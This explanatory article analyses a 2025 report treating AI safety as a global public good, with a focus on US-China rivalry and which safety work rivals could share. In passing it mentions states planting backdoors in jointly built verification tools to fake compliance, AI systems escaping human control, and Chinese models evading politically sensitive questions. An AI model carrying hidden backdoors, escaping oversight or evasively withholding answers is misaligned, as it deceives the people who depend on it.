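# The United States, China and the idea of AI safety as a global public good in the 2025 report by Kayla Blomquist, Elisabeth Siegel and co-authors

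## The report, its authors and what it says about the two countries

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. In economics, a public good is something everyone can benefit from and one party can use without leaving less for others. In March 2025, Kayla Blomquist, Elisabeth Siegel and colleagues asked in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* whether the idea of a public good is useful for AI safety. If safety is a good that the whole world shares, the tools economists have built for climate, peace and public health might explain why countries underinvest in it and what could get them to cooperate.

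Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so any plan for sharing AI safety worldwide depends heavily on whether the two governments would go along with it. The report discusses this problem only in general terms, even though several of its authors study US–China relations professionally.

The authors state three times that they are not advocating specific policy measures. They offer a research agenda instead, with open questions under seven headings. Some questions are very broad, such as which AI risks need collective action at all. Others are fairly practical, such as how an auditor could tell real safety progress from "safety-washing", which means using safety language to describe work that mostly makes systems more capable. The authors do call for approaches that separate safety work from capability work where a credible line exists, and that share safety advances in ways that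 protect security interests, perhaps through trusted intermediaries. But they propose no treaty and ask nothing of any particular government.

Two chapters of analysis precede the agenda. In one, the authors look for AI's equivalent of clean air or disease control and compare four international statements from 2024. The other covers politics, where most of the difficulties lie. Talk of shared responsibility may let the leading developers and states avoid their particular responsibility. Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, or requires capable systems, which the authors call safety-capability entanglement. Poorer countries may also see safety requirements as one more obstacle to their development.

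### Public goods and free-riding

Blomquist and colleagues sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. That gives four kinds, here with one of the authors' examples for each:

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
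| **Non-rivalrous** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A global public good is a public good whose benefits reach people worldwide. Examples include the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war.

AI safety could plausibly count as a global public good. If a laboratory finds a reliable way to keep advanced AI systems under human control, and developers adopt it, people in both Kenya and Norway are safer. The Kenyans' safety doesn't reduce the Norwegians', and the laboratory would struggle to protect one group from a worldwide disaster without protecting the other.

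Blomquist, Siegel and their co-authors point out that the ingredients of AI safety (computing power, research money and skilled people) are all rivalrous and excludable. A country may also want to keep a safety tool to itself to preserve a technological lead. So "AI safety is a global public good" works best as a claim about the result, a world in less danger from AI, and can be false of the tools that produce that result.

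Public goods are hard to fund. Suppose ten countries face the same AI risk, and a safety program that costs 100 would be worth 30 to each of them. The program is worth having, because together they would gain 300. But a country that paid for it alone would lose 70, whereas it would gain 30 if another country paid. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, which economists call free-riding, and if they all wait, there is no program.

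Companies face a similar problem. A developer that delays a product for more testing bears the cost itself, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing. Blomquist and colleagues therefore expect markets to supply too little safety, even when everyone involved would prefer more.

There is an exception if one of the ten countries stands to gain 120 from the program. That country would pay the 100 by itself, and the other nine would benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety in this way, for their own reasons, but add that powers acting alone could also push each other into a race.

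### The authors and the Oxford China Policy Lab

Blomquist and Siegel contributed equally and randomized the order of their names. Sixteen people signed the report in all, and it carries a notice that "authorship does not imply agreement with every point made in this paper", so it would be a mistake to quote a line from it as the view of Siegel or any other single signatory. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank that also published the report, states that it takes no institutional positions on policy.

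Four of the sixteen authors come from organizations with a base in China. Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety and governance with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Jing Zhao is at Tsinghua University and Kai Jia at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Zhao and Jia also appear to have co-written one of the four statements that the report compares, a 2024 Chinese report on AI safety as a public good. Its citation lists a "Jia, K." and a "Zhao, J." as authors and links to the website of Jia's university.

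Three other authors, Blomquist, Siegel and Scott Singer, list the Oxford China Policy Lab as an affiliation. The lab describes itself as an interdisciplinary hub of China-focused research at Oxford that aims to reduce global risks from competition between the United States and China. Blomquist and Singer co-founded it, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Kayla Blomquist* and Just Security's *Scott Singer*, and both have directed it. Blomquist had earlier spent four years as a diplomat in the US Mission to China, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kayla Blomquist*. Singer is also at Carnegie, where he co-directs a program on Chinese AI and convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts.

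The Lab does research, runs training and gives advice. In a September 2025 newsletter, *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more*, its head of policy engagement wrote that his colleagues had briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders over the previous year. The newsletter also carries a notice that the experts' research is their own and not the Lab's position. Some of the Lab's money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Another of the sixteen authors, Imane Bello, works there. The Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) lists a recommended grant of $252,000 in general support.

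People from the Lab head the report's list of authors, but that does not make it a Lab publication. Its last pages describe the partner organizations as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (a research group at the University of Oxford), Concordia AI and Carnegie, and do not include the Lab. All three authors from the Lab also signed as members of the Oxford Martin group. The report documents little connection to the Lab beyond their authorship.

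The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Elisabeth Siegel* lists her as a 2023–2024 fellow of the Lab, where she also directed a conference for policymakers on AI and international relations. *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*, the notice for the 2025 round, describes three months of part-time training on US–China relations and emerging technology. Siegel's main work is a doctorate in Oxford's politics department on the stories people tell about AI as a matter of national security, and on why state leaders decide to fund AI and use it in critical functions of the state. OxTalks, the university's events listing, shows that she and Blomquist spoke together at Oxford in November 2024 on US–China "Track II" diplomacy, which means talks between experts who don't formally represent their governments. A workshop on the draft report followed in December.

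For what Siegel herself thinks about the two countries, a better source is a 2026 episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe. She argued there that much of the story of an AI race between the United States and China was manufactured. Her starting point is the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the Chinese government released in 2017 and which many Americans took as a "Sputnik moment". Siegel reads the plan as a wish list from a country that saw itself as the underdog, with much of the work left to regions that were competing with each other for central funding. Translation may have made things worse. Chinese has no articles, so a line about becoming *a* primary AI power can turn into one about becoming *the* primary AI power. (She was careful to say that translation is not her specialty and that she couldn't settle the point.)

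Siegel attributed much of the story of an AI race between the two countries to a few well-connected people, above all Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt was already advising the US defense establishment when he began to warn loudly about China, and he later chaired a national commission on AI and security. Siegel didn't claim that the story would never have existed without him. Trade tensions were already rising, and many people were making large claims about AI. Her main complaint was that neither government could explain where the race was going, and that people had come to see even joint safety research as helping the other side.

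That history is entirely missing from the 2025 report, though the worry about helping a competitor is in it.

### Where the two countries appear

The report names the United States and China in only a handful of passages and has no section on relations between them. It also never mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles for governing AI that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023.

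The main text mentions the United States twice. The first mention is in a sentence about President Biden's executive orders of January 2025. The second is about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which led to safety improvements inside the United States before it contributed to international standards. The authors use this example to argue that safety rules often start within one country and then spread to others.

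China appears mainly in Appendix A, which covers the four international statements. One came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists "from China and the West". In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for recognition of AI safety as a global public good. Another is the Chinese report that Jia and Zhao seem to have worked on, released in Shanghai in July 2024. Blomquist and colleagues also discuss it in the main text, but they identify it as Chinese only in the appendix. The remaining references to China are in the description of Concordia AI at the back and the affiliations on the authors' page.

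The report gives more space to the rivalry than to either country, but never names the rivals when discussing it. The authors describe great powers whose separate decisions could feed a race, and states that hold back on safety for fear that "strategic competitors" will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. They also suggest that advanced countries outside any rivalry could take the lead on safety, but concede that the states with the most advanced AI are currently competing with one another. It's hard to read that last remark as being about anyone other than the United States and China, but this is the reader's inference, and anyone who cites the report on US–China relations should say so.

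The authors don't explain the omission. Perhaps a text without names was easier for sixteen people at institutions in several countries to sign. They may equally have wanted an argument that would hold for any pair of rivals.

### The American measures of January 2025

In a sentence that needs correction, Blomquist and colleagues write that Biden's executive orders moved toward restricting the international transfer of AI technology, and that such measures could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". They cite only one order as evidence, which Biden signed on 14 January 2025.

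That order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), is about building data centers in the United States. Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on federal land that private companies could lease, aiming to have the data centers fully operating by the end of 2027. The companies would have to cover their own costs and bring enough new clean power to match what they used. One stated reason for building at home is to keep adversaries from getting hold of powerful future systems. But the section on engagement abroad asks for a plan to work with allies on building "trusted AI infrastructure" around the world, which suggests the opposite of a ban on transfer.

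The authors were probably thinking of a different measure from the same week, the AI diffusion rule, which was a regulation rather than an executive order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on 13 January and gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply with most of it. The rule did concern transfer. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would have required licenses worldwide for certain advanced chips and imposed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers inside a trained AI system that determine how it behaves.

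So the authors' point holds, with a better citation. Export licenses let a government keep others from obtaining a technology, which makes that technology closer to a club good than to a public good. But the authors make this point in a passage on whether AI technologies are a public good, and it doesn't automatically apply to AI *safety*. A country that can't buy the best chips would still benefit if developers elsewhere avoided a catastrophe.

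President Trump revoked the data center order on 23 July 2025 with one of his own, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which kept the goal of building quickly on federal land but dropped Biden's clean-power conditions. The Commerce Department had already announced on 13 May, two days before most exporters had to comply with the diffusion rule, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted at the time that BIS still planned to issue a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, and had given no timeline for the replacement.

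## Which safety work rival states could share

The argument about rivals starts from two premises that hold for any group of countries: the benefits of safety cross borders, and each country would rather others did the safety work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contains the same argument about free-riding, with the complication that a government can sign a safety agreement and secretly continue development through classified programs or private companies.

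Rival states also fear that the other side will hold back on AI safety and spend what it saves on military AI or an economic lead. Blomquist and colleagues argue that this fear creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by holding back whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had contributed.

Research on AI races partly supports this. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while the same disaster threatens both. They can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people race in pairs and choose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers varied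 the private cost of taking risks, but their main finding was that falling behind drove participants toward unsafe development. People playing an idealized game aren't governments, but the result fits the fear that a state which thinks it is losing will cut safety first.

Still, a great power may supply safety in its own interest, as in Olson's privileged group. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent AI, so each has an incentive to share solutions to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

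### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these pressures interact. Suppose two rival states can each supply one safety measure using 6 units of resources, and every measure gives each state a benefit worth 4 units. A state that supplies the only measure loses 2 units, while its rival gains 4. If both supply one, each uses 6 units and receives 8, for a net gain of 2. But each would gain more by letting the other act alone, so neither supplies anything.

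Now suppose the danger is greater, so that a measure is worth 8 to each state. A state gains 2 by supplying a measure even if its rival does nothing. So both states supply one, and each gains 10.

Finally, suppose supplying a measure means handing over know-how, and the supplier loses 5 in advantage as a result. A state that supplies the measure alone now loses 3 overall. Neither state supplies it, although each would gain 5 if both did.

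| | A state's result if it supplies alone | If only its rival supplies | If both supply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure worth 4 to each | −2 | 4 | 2 | Neither supplies |
| Measure worth 8 to each | 2 | 8 | 10 | Both supply |
| Measure worth 8, with 5 in lost advantage | −3 | 8 | 5 | Neither supplies |

(If a state could use the measure at home without sharing it, it would do that and gain 2, and its rival would get nothing.)

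The result in the last row depends on the size of the lost advantage. If it fell from 5 to 1, a lone supplier would gain 1, and both states would share without a treaty. So it matters a great deal which safety work gives a rival little it could use for other purposes.

### Safety work that adds capability

Safety-capability entanglement, which the authors also call the "safety-capability paradox", is the main source of that lost advantage. Their example is interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Understanding a model better can help people oversee it, but may also help them build riskier applications with it. Another example, from the 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use this method to train a model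 on people's judgments of its answers, which can make the model both safer and more capable.

Blomquist and colleagues sort safety work into two lists:

| Separable from capability | Entangled with capability |
|---|---|
| Monitoring tools that detect harmful content or discrimination | Alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI |
| Testing protocols and evaluation frameworks | Evaluation frameworks that require sophisticated AI reasoning |
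| Incident response protocols and documentation standards | Reliability improvements that make systems perform better |
| Tools for auditing and explaining AI behavior | Scalable oversight, meaning ways for people or weaker systems to supervise stronger ones |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

The two lists are a useful first guess, but the line between them is unclear. Evaluation frameworks appear on both. A page later, the authors name interpretability tools and oversight mechanisms as work that developers might credibly separate from capability, although they had earlier used interpretability as their example of work entangled with it. They also offer no test for sorting new kinds of work.

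A bigger difficulty is that alignment research is on the entangled list. It is the safety work each state has most reason to want its rival to have, but it is also among the hardest to share.

The usual Cold War precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs for these devices with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this and other cases, including failed attempts at cooperation with Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes his finding that sharing more complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks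 exposing sensitive information. Modern alignment methods are probably much more like these complex technologies than like early permissive action links.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that rivals could get around the problem by relying on trusted intermediaries or on advanced countries outside the rivalry. The rivals could also agree on selective disclosure, with each revealing the principles of a safety method but withholding sensitive details.

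In the worked example, each remedy would reduce the 5 in lost advantage. The authors don't say how any of them would work between two particular countries, though. Selective disclosure may also leave a state with little to share if a method depends on the sensitive details it withholds.

### Three ways to supply safety

How much two rivals need each other also depends on the kind of good. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three.

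Some goods require a joint effort. The authors give the example of regulating ozone-damaging chemicals, which required both the countries that made them and the countries that used them to take part. Shared standards for assessing AI safety might be similar. Two rivals that try to supply such a good face the free-riding problem in the first row of the table. The authors also warn of "regulatory flight", where developers move to places with lighter rules.

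Other public goods are only as strong as their weakest link. A disease that one country fails to detect can spread to the rest, and so could an AI system that escapes human control in one country. A careful state with a careless rival therefore gains little from more protection at home and would do better to help the rival. The case for sharing is strongest for goods of this kind.

A third kind of good needs only a single best shot. If one state finds a reliable way to prove that an AI system will behave as specified, the other only has to adopt it. One great power could therefore supply the good alone if it were willing to share it. But it may be unwilling. Bucknall and colleagues point out that methods for proving things about a system can reveal properties its own developers didn't know about, and a state might prefer to keep those to itself.

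### Four areas of technical cooperation

The most direct test of the two lists is the April 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues. Its 22 authors examined four areas in which cooperation was already emerging or had prominent advocates. For each, they asked whether working with a rival could:

- advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide
- help the rival catch up or pull ahead
- expose secrets about other strategic technologies
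- give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system)

Their ratings are reasoned judgments, and they made no attempt to measure the benefits of cooperation.

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
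| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are best suited to sharing because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting model weights that don't reveal anyone's defenses. The authors worry most about politics, since states and companies have used standard-setting to promote their own interests.

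Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Rivals can limit what they reveal by agreeing in advance on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries let aircraft with certified sensors of a fixed resolution fly over their territory. Inspectors in a data center could still learn about its security systems, and a state could plant a backdoor in a jointly built tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

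Verification isn't on the list of separable safety work, although Blomquist and colleagues ask in their research agenda how to design it. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, and secret programs can make agreements worthless. Verification may deserve higher priority because it addresses both problems, which few other kinds of safety work do.

Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster for safety research, is riskier. A partner could tamper with the computers or use them for something else. But some infrastructure is fairly harmless. Sharing Inspect, the UK's software framework for testing AI models, probably reveals no national secrets.

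Evaluations are the clearest point of disagreement with the list of separable work. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to draw out its full abilities, and the methods they use can also make the model more useful. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their systems. Tests for biological or cyber weapons also require expertise that governments guard closely, so rivals could start with tests for bias or false statements, which don't require it.

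Blomquist and colleagues worry mostly about the spread of capabilities. They mention security interests in general terms but don't discuss sabotage by a partner and say little about secrets outside AI. A testing protocol can therefore be safe by their standard, because it doesn't improve anyone's model, and still be unwise to develop with a rival.

The two groups also aren't independent, because Ben Harack, Scott Singer and Robert Trager co-wrote both papers. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the ratings may miss risks that Beijing would care about.

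Some cooperation was already happening. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans. It kept that position in Bucknall and colleagues' data, which exclude the incomplete years 2023 and 2024. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, and the figures do not show whether the joint work was in low-risk areas.

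### What the two countries' documents have in common

Safety work can be safe to share but interest only one country. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that concern both. They read 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed, then rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

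| Overlap | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; unexplainable systems; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

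The grades don't show some large differences. For example, both countries had begun to worry about AI and chemical or biological weapons, but American officials asked how much AI would add to an attacker's abilities, while a state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography. One draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft left them out.

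Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss which dangerous capabilities to test for, what thresholds should count as red lines, and how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Governments can agree on what to test without telling each other how, so this need not conflict with the warning about joint evaluations. For reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, they recommend talks on technical standards, limited to the safety of commercial products. That limit is sensible, because Blomquist and colleagues put reliability improvements on the entangled list. The two countries could agree on a standard for measuring reliability without sharing the engineering that improves it.

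The American half of the evidence is dated, because the researchers collected their documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that some American priorities, including a role in setting global standards, have survived changes of president. The grading also involved a lot of judgment. Two authors graded each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team didn't formally measure how consistently its members coded the passages.

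### What scientists from competing companies would share

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an international conference of AI scientists. It argues that some safety advances benefit everyone while giving "minimal competitive edge", and compares them to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus cooperate.

The Singapore group met again in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Its updated list of priorities was more specific about what competitors could share. Contributors, who included staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic, saw a common interest in thresholds for unacceptable risk, in incident reporting, and in hardware that lets others verify that a developer is keeping its commitments without revealing the developer's secrets. They also wanted cooperation on the risks of open-weight models, which anyone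 can download and modify, because a model released in one country quickly reaches all the others.

Neither the 2025 lists nor the four areas above include a proposal to share filters that remove child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data. Filters are easy to share, and no developer needs this content. But a very detailed filter for weapons material might reveal which information is dangerous, so developers would probably have to share that part more carefully.

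The scientists were as cautious about scalable oversight as Blomquist and colleagues were, warning that developers could use such methods to build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably. They were more optimistic about evaluations, and described better tests for dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest. Even if everyone wants such tests, developing them together could still be risky.

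The Singapore group's agreement with the earlier papers is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Brian Tse, Kwan Yee Ng and Imane Bello, three of the public-goods report's sixteen authors, also helped to run or write the 2026 update, which cites both that report and the paper on technical cooperation. But the Singapore group included people from major Chinese technology companies, and neither earlier paper had an author from one.

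Incident reporting has the broadest support. It appears on the separable list, among the low-risk protocols and in the Singapore priorities. The two governments have also acted on it. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. To use the channel well, they will need to agree on what counts as an incident and what each side has to tell the other.

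## What Chinese sources mean by a public good

Since Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, Chinese officials and scholars have used the phrase "public good" for four things: AI itself, the proposals and organizations that China offers the world, the ability to govern AI, and AI safety. Blomquist and Siegel's report is about only the last of these. The Initiative is China's main statement of principles on AI, but it does not mention public goods.

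In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published in an official English text by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Chinese government mainly asked for access to AI. It said that every country, large or small, strong or weak, should have the same right to build and use AI whatever its social system, and that AI technologies should be available on open-source terms. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also wanted a stronger voice for developing countries and supported talks within the United Nations on an institution to govern AI.

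The Initiative also covers safety. In it, China called for testing based on how risky a system is, human control of AI, and joint action against terrorists and criminals who misuse it. But China did not argue there that countries will do too little safety work because each can rely on the others. Its main complaint was that a few countries shut the rest out, which in economic terms is an objection to AI as a club good.

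### How the phrase spread

Nine months later, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily (2024), called the Initiative "an important public good that China offers the world". In this use, the public good is a proposal, with China as the donor. After the 2025 World AI Conference, a China Daily commentary said China hoped to turn its whole vision of AI governance into "a universal public good".

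At that conference, in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang argued that AI itself should be an international public good, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The government didn't publish his full remarks, so it's hard to know how precisely he meant it. The action plan released the same day, which Xinhua published in full as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as already "an international public good that benefits mankind". Many people could share Li's wish, but the plan's description is wrong about any AI system whose owner charges for access or keeps it secret.

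The plan also includes serious safety proposals, such as shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognize, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and more spending on interpretability. Concordia AI was unsure how far these would be carried out. The plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government, which hadn't publicly named any body to implement it.

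Li proposed a new international organization in the same speech, and Xi presented the idea to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in South Korea on 1 November 2025. He hoped the organization would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The center, at Fudan University in Shanghai, also hoped that AI would "truly" become an international public good, which implies that it isn't one yet.

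Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. Under the agreement, WAICO is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

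Xi opened that year's World AI Conference the next day. Xi (2026), in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. He also promised centers for applying AI in cooperation with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The conference chair's statement described WAICO's purpose mostly in terms of development: helping countries of the Global South speed up their AI work, become better able to use and govern AI, and catch up. Other passages in the statement address safety, including a call for leading companies to put guardrails on their models.

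Most of this happened after Blomquist and colleagues published their report in March 2025. The Initiative and the *People's Daily* article were already available to them, but Li's speech and WAICO came later.

### The Chinese wording

In his 2026 speech, Xi described China as 国际公共产品的提供者, a "provider of international public goods", in AI. The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is close to the Chinese, describing China as "providing international public goods relating to AI". Xi didn't include any safety techniques in his examples, which were the Initiative, a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, two Chinese plans for international cooperation, and WAICO.

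The noun 公共产品 is a normal Chinese term for what economists call a public good, although 产品 alone means "product". Scientists also use it. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a Chinese account of the scientists' meeting in Venice in September 2024, calls AI safety a 全球公共产品, a "global public good". So Xi and the scientists used the same noun for different things, and a better translation wouldn't remove the difference.

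The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose. An English article from Xinhua Silk Road on the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses "AI Safety Public Goods" in a heading and "AI security public product" in the text below it. An American reader could easily take the first to mean work on controlling AI systems and the second to mean work on defending a country.

### Governance or safety

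Jing Zhao and Kai Jia seem to have co-written the Chinese working report on AI safety that came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. This description is based on the short summary by Blomquist and colleagues, who attribute the working report to government and academic institutions.

Blomquist and colleagues describe the public good in the working report as mainly the ability to govern AI. A country that learns to regulate AI well can teach others without losing anything. They compare this to the shared rules for nuclear safety and aviation. The working report covers reliability and fairness as well as safety, and it emphasizes practical implementation, balanced development and coordination among many kinds of organizations. Its title includes "safety", but the file they link to is named "AI Governance as Global Public Commons", which fits their summary better.

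Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the scientists who met in Venice two months later for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They meant something narrower by "global public good". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) uses the phrase in its title and in one sentence, and doesn't define it. Its argument is that if people lose control of advanced AI or use it maliciously, the result could be catastrophic for all of humanity, so every country has a stake in preventing it.

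The scientists made three proposals:

- National safety authorities should agree on model registration, incident reporting and plans for emergencies.
- Before deploying a model above certain capability thresholds, developers should have to make a strong case that it is safe, subject to independent audits.
- Governments and philanthropists, among others, should fund independent research on safety and on ways to verify safety claims. The funds should grow to a significant fraction of what the world spends on AI research and development.

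They also suggested that countries could discourage free-riding by making access to their markets depend on compliance with global safety standards. A country that ignored the standards would still benefit from a safer world, but its companies could lose access to foreign markets.

In the longer term, the scientists wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. This goal is in some tension with the Initiative, under which every country has an equal right to develop AI. The two are compatible if the limits bind everyone, including the United States and China. But if the limits took effect only after those two countries had built very powerful systems, the result could look to other countries much like the technological monopoly that the Initiative opposes.

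Chinese experts also use the narrower meaning, so it is not a Western import. Yao and Zhang are both at Tsinghua University. According to Concordia AI, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology argued at a Shanghai forum two months before the Venice meeting that independent safety testers provide a public good because they can lower the cost of safety for the whole industry. The IDAIS scientists held their next meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, in the same week as Li's speech.

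### How each use fits the economist's definition

The things that China offers or promotes as public goods do very differently on the economist's two tests.

| | Does use by one leave less for others? | Can others be shut out? |
|---|---|---|
| Training places | Yes | Yes |
| WAICO membership | Probably not much | Yes |
| Released model weights | No | Hardly, once released |
| Published lessons about governance | No | Hardly, once published |
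| A lower risk of AI catastrophe | No | No |

The training places fail both tests, so in economic terms they are private goods that China is giving away, though they may do a lot of good. Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, so if 100 countries shared them equally, each would get ten a year. A place that goes to an engineer from Laos is not available to one from Kenya, and China can decide who gets it.

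WAICO is harder to classify. The conference chair's statement describes it as open to all countries, but that is a policy. The economist's test is whether anyone *could* be kept out, and the members of an international organization can usually turn an applicant away. The classification also depends on what WAICO produces. Countries that never joined could use a good safety standard if WAICO published one, but if it mostly runs programs for its members, it supplies a club good at best.

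Like any document on a public website, the Initiative itself passes both tests, because anyone can read it and reading it doesn't use it up. Whether it benefits the world depends on what governments do with it.

Open-weight models are the strongest case for treating AI itself as a public good, because one person's copy doesn't use up anyone else's. Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), on the day of Xi's speech. But running a model of that size takes a great many chips, which are scarce and easy to withhold.

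A model that anyone can copy freely can still be dangerous. If a released model turns out to be useful to attackers, its developer can't recall the copies, and people who never downloaded it can be harmed. Economists call something like this a public bad, because the harm spreads the way a public good's benefits do. So even if a government is right that open models resemble a public good, it can make the world less safe by encouraging their release.

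The ability to govern AI does fairly well on both tests if it means knowledge. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that the experts and institutions needed to apply such knowledge may be in short supply. Xi's training places aren't a public good themselves, but they could help poorer countries use this knowledge, which seems a better argument for them than calling China a provider of public goods.

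### The critics and the Chinese replies

The most detailed criticism concerns censorship. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that Chinese models used abroad carry controls designed for China's domestic politics. Among other things, Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that undermines national unity. Testers have found that leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, or repeat the government's line.

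Open weights make this easier to spread, because developers in poorer countries often start from the cheapest capable model. Wang cites a Ugandan chatbot, built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. One chatbot is weak evidence of a wider pattern, and in principle developers can retrain an open model, which they can't do with a closed one. But when companies outside China deployed a DeepSeek model, some tried to remove the bias and failed, and others didn't try.

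Wang's second criticism is that the governance China promotes puts state sovereignty first, gives little attention to anyone other than governments, and makes no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information. The text of the Initiative partly supports this. It mentions privacy and lists "freedom" among common values, but it does not mention freedom of expression or access to information. However, China did invite companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individuals to take part.

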